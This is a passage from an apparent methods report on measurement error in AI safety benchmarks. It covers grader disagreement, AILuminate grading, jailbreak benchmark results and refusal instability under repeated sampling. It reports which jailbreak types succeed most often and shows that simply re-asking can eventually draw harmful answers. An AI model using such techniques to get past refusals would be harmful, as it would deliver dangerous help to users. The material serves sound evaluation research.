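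Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a fuller version of the formula that includes interactions, such as a grader being unusually strict about particular responses. Messing applied it to three graders' judgments of 141 responses, which four models gave to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. The wording of the graders' instructions contributed less than 0.5%. Three graders are too few to estimate the 43.8% figure precisely, but grader-related terms remained the largest part of the variance whichever grader Messing left out.

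A larger test can make the ordinary interval more misleading. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses is better. He calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one grader and one version of its instructions, then checked how often they contained the average result across three graders and five versions. They did so reasonably often with 100 comparisons but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the larger sample narrowed the intervals around one setup's result, which differed from the average.

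A grader's strictness distorts comparisons between models less than it distorts each model's own rate, because any strictness that affects both models equally cancels out. For example, the automated grader put o1's safety 4.5 points below the human figure and Claude's 11.1 points below. The shared 4.5 points cancel out, but Claude's additional 6.6 points account for most of the apparent gap between the models.

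*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that more test items cannot remove this remaining error either. Anand had nine graders score models' answers on benchmarks of general answer quality and calculated how much of the variation in scores would reflect real differences between models. With a single grader and unlimited items, that share could not exceed 0.60 on MT-Bench. The limit rose to 0.80 when Anand left out three graders that few people would choose today, including a deliberately weak one. In a separate design, where graders picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the limit was 0.99. The limit depends on the grading method and on which graders count as reasonable choices.

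### One fixed setup or many possible ones

People disagree about what to publish because they disagree about whether a given wording or grader is a fixed part of the test or one sampled from many equally good ones. In generalizability theory, the researcher decides this. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, describes the alternatives as conditions "the researcher considers equally acceptable".

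The standard error depends on how broad the claim is. If the claim is that the model refuses about 95% of such requests under this procedure, the wording and the grader are fixed, and the last two terms of the formula are zero. The standard error in the running example is then 0.97 points, and the ordinary confidence interval is correct. If the claim is that the model refuses about 95% of such requests under any reasonable procedure, the wording and the grader are draws from a larger set. The same data then give a standard error of 5.1 points, and those two terms make up 96% of the variance. NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy applies the same idea to the choice of questions.

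Benchmark designers have reasons to prefer a fixed procedure, mainly that it makes results comparable, but many readers of a safety report want to know how the model will behave in use. Users choose how to word their requests, so the wording can hardly be treated as fixed for that purpose. A company that runs its chatbot with one system prompt, however, can reasonably treat that prompt as fixed when describing its product. The result may not apply to other businesses that build on the same model with their own instructions.

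Graders are the hardest to classify as fixed or sampled. Messing treats wordings as sampled but graders as fixed, since evaluators usually pick a grader deliberately. But Messing's intervals still include a term for generalising to new graders, which makes them too wide for a reader who cares only about the chosen graders. They cover the true value 99% to 100% of the time instead of 95%. The tutorial on language learners recommends treating models as sampled if the conclusion is meant to hold for competent language models in general.

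Graders must also apply the same definition of harm to be interchangeable. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, had the graders of five benchmarks label the same responses. On one set of prompts, the benchmark's own grader called 97% of the responses unsafe, while another benchmark's grader called about 12% unsafe. The lenient grader looks for specific harmful details, whereas the strict one counts almost any answer as unsafe. Averaging the two results would mix two definitions of harm, and a wide interval around the average would make the difference in definitions look like random error. The instructions given to a grader need similar care. Messing's versions all keep the same scoring rules, which may help explain why they had so little effect, whereas *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* reports shifts of up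 to 24.2 points from instructions that differ more in structure.

Graders that use the same definition can still share a bias. If three language models all mistake a polite refusal followed by detailed instructions for a safe response, they will agree and the grader term will be small. Only a comparison with trusted human labels would expose the error. Messing likewise presents the method as a measure of reliability and leaves the graders' correctness to outside evidence.

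Treating conditions as sampled is also difficult in practice, because a test with one wording and one grader can't show how much results vary across wordings or graders. Three graders provide some information, but a 95% interval based on the spread among three values needs a multiplier of 4.3 instead of 1.96. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) illustrates this problem with four safety benchmarks and four ways of deploying six models. The estimated reliability of a combined safety score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, which rules out very little.

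A simpler option is to publish the rate for each setup. Messing recommends this sensitivity report for conditions that the evaluator treats as fixed. It requires no assumption about how the evaluator sampled the wordings or graders, and readers can look up the setup closest to their own. The swing is a convenient summary, but it tends to grow with the number of setups. If rates vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points and follow a bell curve, the expected swing is about 3.4 points with two wordings and 9.2 points with ten. A developer that tests more thoroughly will therefore seem to have a less stable model unless the report also gives the number of setups and the individual rates.

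### Reliability as a separate measurement

Stability under different conditions can also be a separate result from the error in an average. Four Princeton University researchers argued for this in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted in March. The NIST draft gives voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests, mainly tests of capability. The researchers asked NIST to make reliability a standard objective of evaluation and to recommend that reports include how much results on each task vary across runs and how much performance changes when testers alter the inputs or the environment.

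They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, using twelve measures of reliability. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally, which an average score alone would not have shown.

The underlying study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), now covers 15 models, including some from 2026, and reaches much the same conclusion. Each model worked as an agent, using tools to complete 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. The researchers ran every task five times and also tried five paraphrases of its instructions. Most models coped well with simulated technical faults, such as tools that returned errors, but sensitivity to paraphrasing varied widely between models.

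The study used legitimate tasks, so it doesn't show whether refusals are equally unstable. A safety report would also need to change the study's measure of prompt robustness. Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate on paraphrased tasks by the original success rate and cap the result at 1. If paraphrasing lowered a refusal rate from 95% to 88%, that measure would look reassuring at 0.93, even though the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse would have more than doubled, from 5% to 12%.

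## What benchmark designers object to

The designers of the best-known safety benchmarks have reservations about complicating a single result, though they don't deny that their scores are uncertain, and some have tried to measure the uncertainty. They state some of these reservations openly, but readers have to infer others from the design of the tests.

### A verdict for non-specialists

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety benchmark that gives each AI system one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. The benchmark comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit whose board includes academics and companies of all sizes. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy violations. Some prompts ask for harmful material directly, while others use simple tricks, such as claiming that the user is a safety researcher.

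Several language models grade the responses jointly, because a single grader might be biased towards models from its own developer. MLCommons keeps the prompts secret. It also does not disclose which graders it uses or how it combines their labels, since a developer with the same graders could use them as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe system.

The system's score is the percentage of its responses that violate the benchmark's safety standard. To turn this into a grade, MLCommons usually divides it by a reference score. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that are relatively open and have under 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and uses the worse of their two scores.

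| Grade | Rule | Violating responses if the reference score is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violating responses | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference score | From 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score | 6% or more |

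Ghosh and colleagues want the overall grade to support "Boolean decision-making by nontechnical users", who need to know whether to release, buy or permit a system. A purchasing manager may not know whether a violation rate of 2% is good, and the reference score provides that context. It also guarantees that at least two small, open models earn a Good or better, so the standard is attainable. A page of intervals could leave the same manager with no usable answer. In an appendix on how benchmarks can mislead people, the designers list users who skip the disclaimers or misunderstand the charts.

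The drawback of grades is that systems with nearly the same score can fall on either side of a boundary. With a reference score of 2%, a system that scores 2.9% is Good and one that scores 3.1% is Fair. The difference is 24 responses out of 12,000, which could easily be chance. Yet systems that score 1.1% and 2.9% are both Good, and the second produces more than two and a half times as many violations.

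A system whose true rate is 2.9% would get a Fair grade in about a quarter of repeated tests with new prompts, even if the reference score stayed at 2%. If the true rate were 2.5%, this would almost never happen. The problem is worse for the grades on individual hazards, which use 1,000 prompts each. If 30 of the 1,000 responses are violations, the Wilson interval runs from 2.1% to 4.3%, which includes parts of both the Good and Fair ranges.

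These calculations assume a perfect grader. Ghosh and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty: the choice of prompts, random variation in the responses and grader error, which they consider the largest. They calculate upper and lower bounds for a score from the rates at which the grader passes harmful responses and flags harmless ones, and they acknowledge that the range between these bounds can span several grades. But they argue that the effect on grades is much smaller than it looks, because the same grader scored the reference models, so their scores have the same bias.

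That argument is only partly right. Suppose a system's true violation rate is t, the grader misses a share m of the violations, and it wrongly flags a share f of the harmless responses. The measured rate is then

$$t(1-m) + (1-t)f$$

Missed violations shrink both scores by the same factor, which cancels when one score is divided by the other. False alarms add almost the same amount to both scores, which pulls the ratio towards 1. For example, suppose the true violation rates are 2% for the system and 1% for the reference, and the grader misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of non-violating responses. The measured rates are then 2.78% and 1.89%. The true ratio of 2 is graded Fair, but the measured ratio of 1.47 is graded Good. MLCommons tuned its grader to miss as few violations as possible, accepting more false alarms, so the remaining errors are mostly false alarms, which division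 doesn't remove.

A plain verdict can still include the uncertainty. "Good, borderline Fair" is no harder to read than "Good", and a buyer who requires at least a Good needs to know whether the system clearly qualifies. Ghosh and colleagues seem to agree in principle. Their appendix lists scores without uncertainty as another way to mislead users, and it includes the prominent display of uncertainty estimates among the measures the benchmark has adopted. So AILuminate's designers argue for simple presentation, but they don't argue against calculating or showing the error.

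### Intervals around an invalid number

If the grader is unreliable, a confidence interval could make a wrong number look precise. This concern influenced what MLCommons published about its newer jailbreak test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, both in their original form and inside known jailbreaks.

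One benchmark's designers decided that results for each model on each hazard were too sensitive to publish without margins of error. They withheld those results because any margin they could calculate would cover only sampling variation, not the grader's errors. The grader erred often, passing 16.4% of violating responses and flagging 37.9% of harmless ones.

These errors can't be corrected by simply applying the 37.9% rate to the full test. If the grader had flagged 37.9% of the harmless responses there, the measured violation rate would have been at least 37.9%, even for perfectly safe models. But the measured rates across all models were 11.08% without jailbreaks and 18.65% with them. The grader must have flagged a smaller share of harmless responses in the full test, presumably because it contained more plain refusals, which are easy to grade. A correction would need error rates measured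 on the same mix of responses as the full test.

Leaving out the interval doesn't solve the problem, though, because the rate is just as wrong without it and readers may take a bare number to be exact. Maple and colleagues avoided this for the most sensitive results by publishing neither the rates nor the intervals. They did publish overall results for each model, but warned readers not to treat the absolute rates as "precise point estimates". A developer that has to publish a rate could label its interval "sampling error only" and print the grader's error rates next to it. That would be less satisfying than a single complete margin of error, but it would avoid overstating the test's precision.

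### One procedure for everyone

Designers of public benchmarks care above all about comparability. Mazeika and colleagues called comparisons between earlier papers "effectively meaningless" because those papers had not standardised the length of responses. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) similarly concluded in *JailbreakBench* that changes to system prompts, sampling methods or the way software splits text into tokens can produce "highly variable results", so they built one standard testing pipeline with a temperature of zero and responses of 150 tokens.

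If every developer chose its own wordings, system prompt and grader, a table of refusal rates would partly measure those choices. Developers could also pick the setup that made their model look best. Confidence intervals would not help, because each would describe a different test. MLCommons had this problem with its own jailbreak tests. Jailbreaks raised the violation rate by 19.8 percentage points in an earlier version and by 7.6 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress in safety, because the models, requests, jailbreaks and grader had all changed.

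This is a good argument for testing every model under the same conditions, but a benchmark can use more than one set of them. In SORRY-Bench, for example, Xie and colleagues applied the same 20 rewordings to every request, so anyone who runs the full set gets 21 comparable rates, including one for the original wording.

Testing more conditions can also change which model looks safer. Suppose model A refuses 95% of requests in the standard wording and 85% in a common alternative, while model B refuses 94% and 93%. A test with only the standard wording ranks A first, which is correct for that wording, but a company whose customers use both wordings would probably prefer B.

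Designers also disagree on which conditions to fix. HarmBench and JailbreakBench appeared within a few months of each other in 2024, yet HarmBench allows responses more than three times as long. Both remove randomness from the responses, which HarmBench justifies by efficiency. XSTest also sets the temperature to zero to get deterministic responses. AILuminate instead requires the settings that users get by default or that the developer recommends. A company that advertises its AILuminate result must also keep the model, system prompt and safety features that MLCommons tested. These requirements make the result more relevant to actual use, but they leave more random variation in the score.

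Even a deterministic evaluation needs a confidence interval if its results are meant to apply beyond the behaviours tested. On a conference checklist, Chao and colleagues answered "No" to whether they had reported error bars, explaining that their evaluations were mostly deterministic and that studying randomness in the attacks was beyond the paper's scope. Their answer is understandable, since the checklist's example of error bars involves repeated runs with different random seeds. But JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful behaviours. One attack succeeded on 78% of them against GPT-4, and the 95% interval for its success rate on similar behaviours runs from 69% to 85%, even if the responses are fully deterministic.

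### The cost of repetition

Many designers kept their tests small on purpose. Chao and colleagues chose 100 behaviours so that researchers could evaluate new attacks and defences quickly. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, chose 313 harmful prompts to balance coverage, running time and cost. Even *ProSA* (2024), a study of sensitivity to wording, used only three wordings on two of its benchmarks because access to OpenAI's models was expensive.

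Costs grow quickly because the conditions multiply. If the developer in the running example ran each of the 500 prompts five times under every combination of six wordings and three system prompts, the evaluation would require 45,000 responses. Two graders labeling every response would have to produce 90,000 labels. An academic group that wants to compare 50 models could not easily afford this, and if such reports became compulsory, small groups might stop publishing benchmarks.

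A confidence interval needs no extra responses, because testers can calculate it from the ones they already have. Robustness tests need new responses, but not for every combination of wording and system prompt. The developer could do one ordinary run and four repeats, then try five other wordings and two other system prompts one at a time. That takes 12 passes through the prompts, or 6,000 responses. This smaller design would miss some interactions, such as a wording that works only when there is no system prompt. Testing a random selection of combinations would catch some of these.

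Automated grading adds little to the cost of an evaluation. Souly and colleagues could test and grade a dozen attacks on all their prompts for under a dollar, although careful human labels cost far more.

Souly and colleagues designed their test for researchers who are developing attacks and need frequent feedback. They write that 313 prompts are too few for a "stand-alone, definitive measure of model robustness" and advise model developers to add larger tests. The argument from cost is therefore strongest for quick research experiments and much weaker for companies with the resources to train and release a leading model.

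### Keeping the variants secret

A published test can end up in a model's training data, even if the developer doesn't intend it. Maple and colleagues warn that "open prompts can be trained against and open judges optimized against", which raises scores without making models more robust. Measures of framing sensitivity seem especially vulnerable. If a benchmark publishes five alternative wordings, a developer can train a model to treat those five alike. The measured difference between wordings would then shrink, even if a sixth wording still got past the model's refusals as often as before.

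AILuminate protects its test by keeping prompts secret. Only a tenth of a separate practice set is public, and MLCommons holds further prompts in reserve to replace old ones and check for signs that models have learned them. HarmBench instead sets aside 100 behaviours for development and forbids anyone to tune attacks or defences on the other 410, which are public.

Some designers see training on published prompts as a benefit rather than a loss. Chao and colleagues publish successful jailbreaks partly because developers can train models to resist them. Both views can be right, since such training may make the model safer while ruining those prompts as a test of its safety.

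A report can show robustness by giving the rate for each type of variant while keeping the text secret. Maple and colleagues do this for jailbreaks. Averaged across models, role-play and template jailbreaks produced violations 35.7% of the time, jailbreaks that demand a particular output structure 32.8%, and encoding tricks and several other types between 12.0% and 14.9%. Readers learn which kinds of jailbreak work without receiving a usable one. Keeping the variants secret may also make a test harder to game, since a developer can't tune a model to one known wording.

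When an operator keeps more of a test secret, it has to provide more of the statistics, because outsiders can't calculate the uncertainty themselves. They can't pair two models' results prompt by prompt or see how many prompts are near-copies of each other. Ghosh and colleagues list padding with near-copies as another way a benchmark can mislead, and one remedy in their appendix is to state the number of original prompts. MLCommons has all the responses, so it could publish paired differences and clustered intervals without revealing any prompts.

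### Sensitivity that comes from the test

A large swing does not always mean that a model is erratic. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ask whether sensitivity to wording is a flaw in language models or an artefact of how researchers score them. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions.

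Some conventional scoring methods search a response for an exact answer, while others ignore the response and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. Both can mark a model wrong when its response gives the correct answer in an unexpected form. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Hua and colleagues had another language model compare each response with the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

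Rankings also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between pairs of templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 for four open models on ARC-Challenge. On a maths benchmark whose conventional scoring already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was about 0.96 with either method. This supports the view that crude scoring caused most of the instability elsewhere. A benchmark designer could reasonably conclude that fixing the scoring is better than publishing the variation it causes.

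The same thing could happen with refusals. If a program counts only phrases like "I'm sorry", and a reworded prompt leads a model to decline in different language, the model's refusal rate will appear to fall. When Chao and colleagues compared six graders with expert labels on 300 responses, phrase matching agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and the best language model did so 90.7% of the time. The design of a language model grader also matters. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six graders built on the same language model and finds that they differ substantially in how well they match human labels. The two best break the judgment into smaller questions, such as whether the response refuses and how specific it is.

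But the findings of Hua and colleagues don't show that framing sensitivity in safety tests is an illusion, because all six of their benchmarks have correct answers and none tests refusals. Even when people graded one model's answers to a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, the answers changed between right and wrong across the 12 templates for 27% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. Most of these changes cancel out in an average score, but a user who finds the one wording that gets past a refusal receives the harmful answer regardless of the average.

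A change of wording can also change the request, as in XSTest's pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. A model should respond differently to the two prompts in each pair. Fictional framing is harder to judge. Under AILuminate's standard, a system must not encourage a user to rob a bank, but it may write a scene in which one robber encourages another.

In the running example, the model refuses 475 requests when they are sent alone and 440 when each is presented as research for a novel, a drop of seven percentage points. Suppose 25 of the 35 additional answers are scenes with nothing that would help a criminal. Then the harmless response rate has fallen by only two points, and most of the apparent sensitivity to the framing reflects good judgment about what is safe to write.

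Testers can address this objection by having people check that each variant still asks for the same thing, and by grading the content of responses instead of counting refusals. Under that grading, a model fails on a disguised request only if its response is harmful, so writing a harmless story doesn't count as a failure. The objection is a good reason to measure sensitivity carefully. It would justify omitting the measurement only if most of the known variation disappeared under careful grading, and Hua and colleagues didn't test that for refusals.

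### Regressions too small to be significant

These designers' tests are small enough that developers could use confidence intervals to dismiss bad news, although none of the designers makes this argument. Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 prompts are enough to estimate an attack's effectiveness to within 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 90% confidence in the worst case. A developer could therefore dismiss a real decline in safety of 0.03 or 0.04 as noise.

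Suppose an old model refuses 297 of the 313 prompts and its successor refuses 288. The refusal rate falls from 94.9% to 92.0%, and the number of prompts not refused rises from 16 to 25, an increase of more than half. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.15, so the developer could truthfully report no statistically significant decline. If the developer reported only the two rates, readers would at least see that the rate had fallen.

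But the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 6.7 points to a rise of 1.0, so the data are compatible with a serious decline. Readers who see this interval have more reason to worry than readers who see only the two rates. Pairing the results by prompt would probably narrow the interval.

Developers could also reverse the burden of proof, as medical researchers do in non-inferiority trials. Before the test, the developer states the largest decline it would accept, say two points. It can claim that safety has not got materially worse only if the interval rules out any larger decline. The successor in this example would fail, because the interval extends to a fall of 6.7 points. Under this rule, a small test is harder for the developer to pass because it produces a wider interval.

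The rule also requires more prompts. If two models both have a true refusal rate of 95% and are tested on separate sets of prompts, the developer needs about 1,860 prompts per model for an 80% chance of ruling out a two-point decline. AILuminate's 12,000 prompts would be more than enough, but StrongREJECT's 313 would usually be too few to rule out a decline of that size.

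## Whether a model refuses the same request every time

Most safety tests use each prompt once, but users can repeat a request as often as they like. Because a model's output is partly random, it may refuse a request on the first try and answer it on the second. Such changes usually have little effect on the overall refusal rate, but a user who keeps trying can get the harmful answer.

### How often the label changes

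In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen measured these changes in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Larsen sent each model 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, repeating every prompt under 20 sampling settings that combined four temperatures, from 0 to 1, with five random seeds (numbers that start the random choice of words). A language model then graded all 70,080 responses as refusals, partial answers or full answers.

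Larsen's stability index is the share of a prompt's responses that have its most common label:

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{\max(n_{\text{refuse}},\; n_{\text{partial}},\; n_{\text{comply}})}{N}$$

where each n is the number of responses with that label and N is the total, here 20. A prompt that draws 20 refusals has an index of 1. One request for copyrighted content drew 11 partial answers, 7 full answers and 2 refusals, so its index was 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, which means that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agree. The flip rate is a more sensitive measure, since a single odd label is enough to count.

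| Model | Refusal rate | Flip rate over all 20 settings | Flip rate over five runs at temperature 0 | Flip rate over five runs at temperature 1 | Unstable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 11.8% |

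Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts changed label at least once. A higher refusal rate did not mean more consistent refusals. Qwen 3 had the highest refusal rate and the highest flip rate, while Gemma had the lowest of both.

Labels changed even at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word, so repeated responses should be identical. Larsen thinks this probably happens because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run when they process requests in batches. Llama's five responses to a prompt were identical, character for character, for 73.4% of the prompts, compared with only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5.

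Flip rates are hard to compare across studies because they rise with the number of runs. If a prompt has a 5% chance of an unusual label in each run, the chance of seeing a change is about 23% over five runs and 64% over 20. A flip rate therefore means little unless the report also gives the number of runs.

Larsen also used the Llama results alone to check how well a single response represents a model's usual response to a prompt. The agreement figures given earlier, 98.7% at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% at 1, are how often one response matched the majority label of five. Agreement was 95.1% at 0.3 and 92.8% at 0.7. At a temperature of 1, using the majority of three responses instead of one raised agreement to 94.8%. All these percentages are slightly inflated because the responses being checked also count toward the majority.

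Much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text. Of the 112 prompts on that topic, 89.3% were unstable, and their average index was 0.568. Of the 118 hacking prompts, 22% were unstable, and none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and calls this part of the analysis exploratory, but suggests that models are less consistent where the boundary of harm is unclear. Sometimes quoting a protected passage is less worrying than sometimes helping with an attack, so the same flip rate can be trivial or serious depending on which topics it comes from.

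The study also tested only four small models, and larger ones may be more consistent. Inconsistent grading also caused some of the flips. For Qwen 2.5 at a temperature of 0, at least 9 of the 81 flips came from prompts where all five responses were identical but the grader labelled them differently.

A change from a refusal to a partial answer also counts as a flip, even if the partial answer is mostly warnings. The average flip rate across the four models was 24.9% with three labels (refusal, partial answer and full answer). It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as full answers, and to 11.4% when he counted them as refusals. For a test that measures only whether a response was harmful, the relevant figure is probably between 11.4% and 17.8%.

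### Steady rates from unsteady prompts

A flip rate of 25% may seem incompatible with a precise refusal rate, but changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. If a model refuses prompt i with probability pᵢ and the responses are independent, the refusal rate on a fixed list of n prompts varies between runs with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Suppose a model had a 50% chance of refusing each of 219 of Larsen's 876 prompts (a quarter) and treated the rest the same way every time. Each of the 219 would add 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the variance of the number of refusals, for a total of 54.75. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 7.4 prompts, so the overall refusal rate would vary by only about 0.8 percentage points between runs. Most real prompts that change label get one label more often than the other, so they would add less.

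Results vary more on small tests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on similar themes. When a test was rerun, the difference between the two refusal rates changed by 1 to 6 points.

Changing the temperature can also shift the average, which is separate from random variation. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, drew 100 responses to each prompt at each temperature. Failures rose from about 5.5% of responses at a temperature of 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. In contrast, Larsen found the fewest full answers at a temperature of 1, possibly because the responses had become less coherent.

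Testing at a temperature of 0 can make a model look safer than it is in use. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench. The refusal rate from a single run at a temperature of 0 was above the upper end of the 95% interval for the average rate at a temperature of 1. Rerunning the test at 0 would not have revealed the difference, so developers should test at the temperature that users get.

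When the goal is only to estimate the average refusal rate from a fixed number of responses, testing new prompts is better than repeating the same ones, because repeats don't reduce the error from the choice of prompts.

Broadwater nevertheless argues for testing each prompt many times as well as testing many prompts, because an operator that handles many similar requests needs to know how often each kind fails. Four models compared on about 225 prompts looked similar with three responses per prompt but differed substantially with 20 to 100. Temperature may explain part of the contrast, since the shorter test used only a temperature of 0 and the longer one also used 0.5 and 0.8. But repeated responses show whether failures are spread thinly over many prompts or concentrated in a few, which an average can't show.

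### When a user can ask again

When a model switches between refusing and complying on repeated tries, the switches cancel out in an average refusal rate, but a later refusal doesn't take back a harmful answer the model has already given. To measure the risk from someone seeking harmful help, the relevant figure is therefore the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful response within N tries.

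Suppose every prompt has a 1% chance of a harmful response on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one harmful response in N tries is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which reaches 63% after 100 tries. Such a model would look 99% safe in a test that tries each prompt once, but it would help with most requests if each were tried 100 times.

The same average can also come from a very uneven mix of prompts. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe such a mix. It has parameters α and β and a mean of α/(α + β). With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average failure chance is again 1%, but about two-thirds of the prompts fail less than once in 1,000 tries, while 2.4% fail more than once in ten. Repetition then reveals far fewer new failing prompts, because most of the failures occur on prompts that already failed in earlier tries.

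| Tries per prompt | Every prompt fails 1% of the time | Failure chances follow Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% of prompts always fail, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |

An ordinary test with one response per prompt can't distinguish these models. The gap between them also grows with the failure rate. In the earlier comparison, two models had a 95% refusal rate. After ten tries per prompt, the one that always fails on the same 25 prompts has still failed on only 5% of the list, while the one that fails 5% of the time on every prompt has failed at least once on about 40%.

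Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed how large the effect can be on a real model. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, without any rewording or jailbreak. With one response per request, none of the three graders counted any response as a success. They then sampled 100 responses to each request at a temperature of 0.8, their software's default.

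After 100 tries, a search for refusal phrases found at least one success on 100% of requests, a trained classifier on 80%, and a language model with detailed instructions on 50%. The team's informal reading found about 42%. Some of the extra successes were incoherent text that contained no refusal. Because grader errors accumulate over repeated tries, multi-try results depend even more on the grader than single-try results do.

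Even the lower figures are well above zero, but they are compatible with the first test finding no failures. If all 50 requests had the same chance of failure, a 50% attack success rate after 100 tries would imply a failure rate of about 0.7% per try. A single pass through the requests would then produce no failures about 70% of the time.

Larsen estimated how many tries a persistent user would need to get a full answer. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, at least one of the 20 responses was a full answer. For half of these, the expected number of tries was two or fewer. That number is low partly because the 454 include prompts that the model answers most of the time, and because Larsen left out every prompt without a full answer. It therefore doesn't represent the typical harmful request.

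Repeating tests also uncovers failures when models work as agents. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools over many steps, the share of test scenarios with at least one failure rose for every model as the testers added runs. This share cannot fall with more runs, but it would have stayed flat if the same scenarios had failed each time. Many of the vulnerable scenarios failed within the first few runs, and a smaller group failed only in later runs.

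These tests leave out some protections around a deployed model. For example, a company can limit how fast people send requests or block accounts that keep repeating a refused request. No company can do either when an open model runs on the user's own computer. Multi-try results therefore describe the model itself better than they describe a product with active monitoring.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the probability of at least one confirmed failure changes with the number of tries, and OpenAI already publishes a worst-case score by number of tries. Reporting that probability for a few numbers of tries, such as 1, 10 and 100, would distinguish the three models in the table above.

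### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

Measuring the curve directly with 1,000 tries on each of 500 prompts would require generating and labeling 500,000 responses. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an estimator called SABER that predicts the result from fewer tries, such as 100 per prompt.

Extrapolating each prompt's failure rate from the 100 tries is unreliable for prompts with no observed failures. If k of the 100 tries produce a failure, the predicted chance of at least one failure in N tries is 1 − (1 − k/100)ᴺ, which is always zero when k is zero. But a prompt with a true failure chance of 0.5% per try has a 61% probability of producing no failures in 100 tries, and it will almost certainly produce at least one in 1,000.

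SABER instead estimates the whole distribution of failure chances. It starts from the number of successes for each prompt and finds the α and β that make the full set of counts most likely. A prompt with no successes in 100 tries then counts as evidence of a low failure chance, which need not be zero. For a Beta distribution, the share of prompts with at least one success in N tries has an exact formula:

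$$F_N = 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Setting α = 0.1 and β = 9.9 gives the third column of the table above.

When N is large, the share of prompts that have withstood every try shrinks roughly in proportion to N to the power −α. Feng and colleagues' preferred version of SABER uses this to extend the curve from the last point that testers measured:

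$$1-F_N \approx (1-F_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where n is the number of tries in the test and N the number to predict. In the Beta(0.1, 9.9) example, 78.3% of prompts withstand 100 tries. Multiplying by (100/1,000) to the power 0.1, or 0.794, gives 62.2%. The predicted failure share at 1,000 tries is therefore 37.8%, close to the exact value of 37.3%. Only α affects the extrapolation, and a larger α means that additional tries break through the remaining prompts faster.

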